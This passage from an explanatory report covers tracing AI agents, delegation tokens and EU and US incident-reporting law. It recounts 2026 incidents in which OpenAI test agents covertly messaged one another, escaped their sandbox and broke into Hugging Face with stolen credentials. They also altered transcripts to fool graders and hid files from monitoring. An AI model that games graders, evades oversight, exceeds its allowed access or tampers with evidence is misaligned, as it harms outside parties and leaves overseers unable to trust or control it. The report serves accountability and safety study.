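As Meunier and Major state, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol does not prevent this because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. The protocol works best for tracing when the address belongs to a domain that people already associate with a company.

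The proposal is at an early stage in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The group's charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's steering group. After the first meeting, the IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter* reported that the group had no clear view of its scope. The group approved its first version of the draft only on 1 September 2026. The charter excludes authenticating the end user, dealings between agents, and telling non-participating bots apart from people. A finished standard would therefore help to show which system acted, if its operator cooperates, but not for whom it acted.

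### Authority across two hand-offs

The easiest way to give an agent authority is to give it the company's own password. To the bank, the agent's payments then appear to come from the company, as if an employee had made them. If several agents use the same password, the bank cannot tell them apart. Shared credentials caused the same problem at OpenAI. Giving each agent a credential that only it can use solves this, and lets the company cancel one agent's credential without stopping the others.

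Such a credential identifies the agent but not necessarily its principal. A delegation token, a digital permit containing the names of the principal and the agent acting for it, can identify both. An authorisation server issues the token, usually after the principal consents, and the agent presents it with its request.

This matters more when several agents share the work. Suppose Purchasing agent 3 is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents. It matches the invoice to an order and passes the payment to a sub-agent run by an outside firm. The sub-agent sends the request to a payment service. The firm pays its customers' invoices from its own account and bills the customers at the end of the month.

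| Hand-off | What the recipient sees with ordinary credentials | What the recipient sees with delegation tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The company's customer account | Principal: the company. Agent: Purchasing agent 3 |
| Sub-agent to payment service | The outside firm's account | Principal: the company. Agents: Purchasing agent 3, then the firm's sub-agent |

With ordinary credentials, the sub-agent logs in to the payment service as the outside firm, so the payment service cannot tell which of the firm's customers wanted the payment. The firm may be able to work it out by matching times and amounts in its own log, if it kept one and is willing to open it. The firm knows which customer placed the order, but not whether an employee or an agent did so.

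*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. An OAuth token applies to one service. It cannot connect an agent's activity across services, or a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it.

Several people have proposed extensions to close the gap. Existing standards provide a field for the acting party, but McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that they do not define a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would have the delegating agent record what it is delegating, to whom and under which policy. An authorisation server would check and sign this record, and the token would carry the signed records through each hand-off. The payment service could then follow the chain back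 to the manufacturing company without the outside firm's help. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines such a chain with evidence that the user consented.

These are drafts, and many are never adopted. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), which proposed tokens for agents acting on behalf of users, expired in February 2026.

A complete chain would not have exposed the invoice fraud. Every token would have been valid, because the company had authorised its agent to pay invoices that matched an order. Afterwards, the chain would make it harder for the company to claim that the agent had acted without its authority.

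### From an agent to someone who can answer

Chan and colleagues (2025) call the remaining step "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary can likewise keep the link confidential, releasing the name only when, for example, a court needs it.

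Binding an agent to a person or company gives the injured party someone to approach first, but others may share responsibility for what the agent did. An employee may have given the agent its task, a manager may have reviewed its work, and an insurer may have agreed to cover the loss.

Banks already have to verify their customers, so an agent's payment can be traced at least to an account holder. Many other services record only a pseudonym, and there is no comparable system for dealings between agents.

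A register of agents and their owners would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, presumably because dishonest sites had more use for a certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to look at how organisations should trace the actions of AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should last longer than one task, and how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that NIST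 received over 600 formal responses and is planning a project to demonstrate solutions. The initial project would cover agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are much harder to trace.

### How researchers traced the RubyGems packages

A case from 2026 shows what tracing is like without any of these tools. On 11 and 12 May, someone uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public registry of shared code for the programming language Ruby, and the maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days. Many of the packages collected publicly available documents from British local-government websites. The purpose was unclear at the time, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

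In September, researchers known as the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a private message board for roughly two months (Fortune, 2026). The names on the messages did little to identify their source, because the agents gave themselves 3,700 distinct names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. TechSpot reports that the researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through user names in OpenAI's style, traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT, and visits from IP addresses that OpenAI owns. The IP addresses are the strongest evidence, because an outsider can copy a naming style but cannot easily browse from OpenAI's network. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records, but confirmed that the agents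 were its own.

About a week later, three of the same researchers published a comparison of the wiki messages with the RubyGems packages. They had four kinds of evidence:

| Clue | What the researchers found | Who else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "oai" in the names of hundreds of packages and as the author of 15; one contact address beginning with "openai" | Anyone who can type |
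| Style | Code that a language model appeared to have written | Anyone with a language model |
| Methods | 1,397 packages mentioning r.jina.ai, a web-reading service that the wiki agents used heavily | Other users of the service |
| Files | 49 files that both the wiki agents and the agents behind the June packages had accessed | Someone with the same task, or who had found the wiki messages |

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity to the wiki agents' files and methods the most convincing evidence. That seems right, because the labels alone would also fit a prank. But the 49 shared files relate to a smaller upload of 83 packages on 18 June. The agents behind the May packages used the same methods but sought different files of a similar kind, so the evidence is weaker for the May uploads, which caused the suspension.

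OpenAI then confirmed in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that "our agents used the RubyGems platform to access the internet" and described the agents' tasks as benign. OpenAI did not say in the statement how many of the packages came from its agents.

It took four months to trace the packages, and the researchers needed a second incident that OpenAI had already acknowledged. The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. If this is true, Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the incident in its own logs or knew about it and chose not to tell RubyGems. Better identifiers inside OpenAI would help only in the first case, but an identifier that the RubyGems maintainers could check themselves would have helped in both, because they could have contacted OpenAI in May.

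Other incidents remain untraced. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, though much of it lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but couldn't tell who was running the agents on most of the newly found sites. A company that expects to stay unidentified has less reason to be careful.

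### Anonymity, open-weight models and unlabelled agents

Binding agents to people would remove some of their online anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that this could threaten people's safety if someone publishes their identity, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. Websites could track even an ID without a name across services, as they track browsers with cookies, and an agent that ran a person's errands for years would leave a detailed record of her life. If the deployer keeps a database matching IDs to users, a thief could steal it or a government could demand it.

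An ID can show that a real person is responsible without showing who. For signed web requests, Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or a role rather than an individual. These measures hide the name from the website, but whoever holds the list of names can still lose it or have to hand it over. Limiting where services ask for IDs helps more. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited experiments with IDs, in settings such as financial transactions and contacting strangers. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests.

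The objection hardly matters for the purchasing agent, because the bank already knows the company. It is much stronger for an agent that helps a private person post political opinions, where easier tracing does not seem to justify the loss of anonymity.

Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can run an agent on their own computer, without a deployer to issue an ID or keep records. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs through an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which made it simpler to issue security certificates to websites. Honest users could then get IDs for agents they run themselves and keep access to services that require one. But an automatically issued ID may not show who holds it, so a service that needs someone to answer for a payment would still have to verify a person or company, as banks do. The user could also copy the agent and its ID, and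 *AI Identity* holds that nobody can enforce one ID per instance without tying the ID to particular hardware.

Bad actors will not label their agents, or will label them with someone else's name. A website cannot treat a missing signature as a warning, because most requests from people and programs are unsigned. The usual reply is to have the services that an agent needs require an ID. A telephone company could refuse to connect agents without one, and a bank could refuse their large payments. This works well if the service already checks all its customers. It would be a heavy burden for a registry like RubyGems, which would have to check every volunteer who wants to share code. People can also lend or steal IDs, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as their only evidence. Otherwise, an innocent user might have to prove that the ID system was wrong.

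This objection applies most strongly to fraudsters, but the agents at RubyGems belonged to a large company with a reputation to protect. Such a company could sign its requests voluntarily, or a regulator could require it to. If the uploads had carried OpenAI's signature, the maintainers could have identified the source on the first day. The operators of the British government websites would have learnt less. The agents reached those sites through the RubyGems platform, so the requests came from computers that did not belong to OpenAI and would not have included the signature on the original upload.

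## Reconstructing the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident from its records

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas the invoice fraud involves one agent and one payment. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each reconstructed the break-in from different records. They disagreed about why the agents did it, and nobody outside OpenAI has established why the company did not stop the agents sooner.

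### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave messages for one another and to get online.

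Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents had worked out the expected answers in another way, but they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers.

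Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to cheat. On 11 July, agents looking for clues about the grader broke into Hugging Face, partly by using customers' login credentials that were exposed online. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the company's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

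### Alerts that did not stop the agents

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects agents scanning the research network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and resumes its cyber tests on 7 July |
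| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects unusual account activity connected with Artifactory | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |

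By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had established that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Another team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access earlier, around 26 May. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board on 5 and 6 July, when they were dealing with the second alert. People had read the log and drawn roughly the right conclusion, but it had not reached anyone who both understood its importance and could stop the test, so a more detailed log would not have solved the problem.

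The rebuild closed the weakness that responders had found, but agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, within hours of the tests resuming. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the test continued after the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

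### How credentials hid the agents and then exposed them

Until the rebuild, many of OpenAI's research agents shared the same Artifactory login, so responders could not tell which agent had sent a request. They could still connect the activity to ExploitGym, which was enough to stop the test but not to identify the agents that had started the activity. The July runs alone involved tens of thousands of agents.

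OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new research work during the rebuild. Messages on the next board were still identified only by names the agents had made up, so investigators later had to search the transcripts to find the action that wrote each message.

At Hugging Face, an agent found 14 customers' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them. An agent's action under one of these accounts could therefore look like the work of a customer who had nothing to do with it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) reported the company's view that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own.

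The same stolen credentials then connected the two investigations. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had hidden in a stranger's account at a storage service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account, which made a coincidence very unlikely.

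Making the match took a week from the end of the attack, compared with four months for the RubyGems packages. It was faster mainly because Hugging Face had announced its break-in, OpenAI had got in touch about the credentials, and both had kept evidence that they could compare; better identifiers made little difference.

### The attack as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by using language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attacker's actions. The company later reported recovering about 17,600 actions, in a technical timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

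The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the break-in. According to a passage of the timeline quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face worked from logs the attacker had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. It grouped the attacker's actions into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 of the actions on 11 July, up from 1,135 the day before. That fits the investigators' finding that hundreds of agents switched to the attack that day.

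Hugging Face described the attacker as a single autonomous agent, driven by several OpenAI models, whose goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents and concluded that their main goal was to learn how the grader worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI favours the theft explanation in its own report.

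The outside investigators probably have the better case about the agents' motive. They had the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another, and Hugging Face had neither when it first investigated. Written reasoning can omit what drove a decision, but here the messages are consistent with it. Hugging Face did not need to know the motive to find out which servers and credentials the agents had reached. The motive matters more for preventing a repeat, since removing the test's solutions from Hugging Face would not have deterred agents that were looking for something else.

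### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

Nobody could read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A transcript of two million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all the transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person 65 years of full-time work.

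The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly 400,000 dollars in API credits (credit for using a model through software) that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. An internal research model had powered nearly all the rest.

The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large part of the data for one chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents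 on the message board had approved the change. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The investigators checked what they could by hand but admit they often had to rely on the agents' work. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another company would have removed that particular doubt, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to let an outside model read its confidential transcripts. A model that had taken part in the attack did the classifying, so figures such as the 700 attackers are best read as estimates.

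### What was missing from the records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for its individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. An audit trail like the one for the 40,000-euro payment would have had a timestamp on every entry.

The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example from a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:50 at step 200, they placed step 140 at 14:20. They tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tended to be close together, however, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long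 stretches without one. The estimates are good enough for an hour-by-hour history but may not be precise enough to show which of two agents did something first.

The investigators discovered only by checking that some transcripts were missing altogether. Until the third visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out 15 about the attack, and could find the author of only three in these transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

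For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to what was probably the right agent. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity. Some of the rest was lost when an agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that period. One agent remarked in its reasoning on messages that it had evidently written but could not remember sending.

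The agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

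There was a similar doubt about the message board, because agents had held administrator rights over the server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited entries to any important extent, but couldn't rule it out. If an outside party had received regular hashes of the board's contents, anyone could have checked for such changes.

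The alterations cast doubt on whether the idea that people behave better when they expect to be questioned extends to AI agents. These agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, yet at least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the evidence. Their stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never a human reader. This is somewhat reassuring, but an investigator who later relies on the same transcript will still be misled.

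### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the incident. The investigators answered that it had, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look widely for ways to cheat.

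The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how OpenAI had investigated and planned to respond. It also excluded events after 13 July, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's chief executive at Redwood Research, told the newspaper that this takeover was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

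OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them say so, and they stated that it had not. This safeguard is useful because OpenAI would have been embarrassed if the investigators had refused to sign off.

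The investigators were also under a less visible pressure because they depended on being invited back. They took no payment apart from the API credits, and they stand by their conclusions. But they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

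The investigators make a reasonable case for having accepted the terms. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised its usage limits tenfold so that they could process the data. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back. They learned only on the third visit how the agents had organised their large joint projects and that some of the tampering had worked. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

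The report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it is much less help in judging whether OpenAI took reasonable care. For that, one would want to know why staff let the test continue after 27 June, who knew what on 5 July, and why the tests resumed two days later. The only source on those points is OpenAI's own account, which Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised for a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI has said it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

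### Air-accident investigation as a model

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, told the newspaper that outsiders get access to systems in the aviation and nuclear industries, even though those industries, like AI companies, have intellectual property to protect.

In the United States, air accidents are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator that certifies aircraft. Its investigators take charge of the flight recorders and can subpoena documents and testimony. The airline and the manufacturer normally send technical experts, since few others know the aircraft as well, but the board writes the conclusions. It then recommends changes but cannot order them. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for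 damages, partly so that people will speak more openly.

| | Air accident in the United States | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | Legal powers, including subpoenas | What OpenAI chose to share, in its own offices |
| Published findings | The board decides, within legal limits on trade secrets and some recordings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
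| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site; report within a month of the first visit |

The weakness was that OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, not that it took part, since manufacturers also take part in air-accident investigations. Secrecy is not a convincing reason to refuse wider access. The investigators read confidential transcripts at OpenAI's offices and kept most of the contents out of the published report, and an official body could do the same with training records.

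METR had asked for more the day before the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR also wants the researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, to find out whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and what in their training led to the behaviour. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

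At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has just helped attack another company is sensible, but it also prevents the most informative experiments. An investigating body could require the developer to keep a copy for supervised tests, much as air-accident investigators keep the wreckage.

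Such a body could establish the facts and obtain an explanation, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the company was at fault and what it should pay. The body would also have to hear about the incident. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its agents have escaped a test. Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman backing one of the bills that followed, complained that he could not tell whether the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

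## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

Subramanyam's complaint is true of US federal law, but the European Union and some American states have begun to require companies to report AI incidents. The EU will also require them to keep logs. These duties do not cover most of the agents described so far.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act calls the company that builds a system and puts it on the market the "provider".

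### From log to report under the AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and in daily use. For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, the logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

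For every other high-risk system, the developer must decide which events to log for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A developer could read that narrowly and leave out the exact parameters of tool calls, such as the account number in the invoice fraud. Article 12 doesn't mention protection against alteration, so a plain text file that any manager can edit might satisfy it.

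Article 19 requires the developer to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Each party is required to keep logs only if they are under its control. If an agent runs on the developer's servers, the deployer may control few of the logs and will have to secure access to the rest by contract.

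Keeping logs for six months would have been enough for the RubyGems packages, which researchers traced in four months. Six months is short for a lawsuit, because an injured party may sue years later, and a court cannot order a company to disclose a log that it has lawfully deleted.

The developer must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The developer has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also sets outer limits, counted from the day the company becomes aware of the incident:

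| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A company that rarely checks its logs could therefore stay unaware of an incident for months without missing a reporting deadline. To address this, the Act also requires both the developer and the deployer to monitor the system.

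The first report may be incomplete, which makes the short deadlines more realistic. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Such a rule would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, when the outside investigators could not run the main model. It would still let a company switch off a dangerous model, but the company would have to inform the authorities before retraining the model as part of its own inquiry.

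A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duty to report. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Most reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission immediately. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where one company made both the underlying model and the system built on it. For example,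 OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, but a start-up selling a similar agent built on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority.

The AI Office can copy such a company's records, question its staff, inspect its premises and order it to retain data. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. METR and Redwood had none of these powers at OpenAI. But the inspection power covers only premises in the EU, so inspectors could not use it to enter OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

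Deciding which incidents count as serious may be hard. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies applying the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. A loss of 40,000 euros could be serious harm to property for a small workshop but negligible for a car maker. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance and published a draft on 26 September. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft narrows the duty in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. Companies in those sectors would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and all other incidents under their sector's rules.

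### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the rules on classification, logging and retention. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

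Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect for now because it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

Some systems will be exempt even after 2027. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption makes sense for an X-ray machine but is harder to apply to an AI agent, because developers often replace the underlying model while keeping the product's name. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design. It probably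 should, since a new model can behave quite differently with the same instructions.

### Which agents fall outside the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because of the field it is used in. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The manufacturing company's purchasing agent, which matches invoices to orders and pays them, is not used in any of these fields.

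The other route is through a regulated product, for instance if the AI system is one of its safety components. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A component has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so software that merely automates a task or makes a service more efficient does not have one. A component without a safety function can still count if its failure would endanger people or property. The purchasing agent does not qualify by this route because it isn't part of a regulated product.

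So the purchasing agent is not high-risk, and these articles do not require anyone to log its actions, keep the logs or report the fraud. Tax law requires the company to keep the invoice, but probably not the agent's instructions or configuration. If the company also used the agent to sort job applications, that use would fall under the employment category and the duties would apply.

Coding agents like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database are usually outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, as are OpenClaw agents that write code or publish blog posts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the same exclusion may cover a model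 that has never been released. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose agent with a password and an internet connection can do serious damage in uses the Act does not list.

### The unfinished logging standard

Article 12 leaves so much open that companies are waiting for a technical standard on what to record. ISO/IEC 24970, which two international standards bodies are developing together, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the text as a final draft.

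The European version will take longer. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as its publication date, less than six months before the first high-risk systems have to comply. Even then, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the AI Act only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A developer designing a recruitment agent would do better to build a detailed log now and adjust its format later than to wait for the standard.

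### Reporting laws in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations), whatever the models are used for. It does not apply to deployers, so the manufacturing company would have no duties under it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but has a shorter deadline. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

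| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Safety incident, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
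| Who reads the report | National authority or the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

California requires reports of only a narrow set of incidents. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model or an outsider gains access to the model's files. It also counts if a catastrophic risk materializes, meaning that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds a billion dollars. Even if no one is injured, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

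The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the reporting trigger for deception could plausibly apply. The agents tampered with transcripts and hid files in a stranger's account, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the episode did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. The duty to report an attack by about 700 agents on another company should not depend on whether that reply is right.

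SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law doesn't require an outside audit. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and a developer can comply by describing very little. An auditor with a right to examine the logs could find incidents that the company had missed or decided not to report.

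### Late notice in the Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days after the access.

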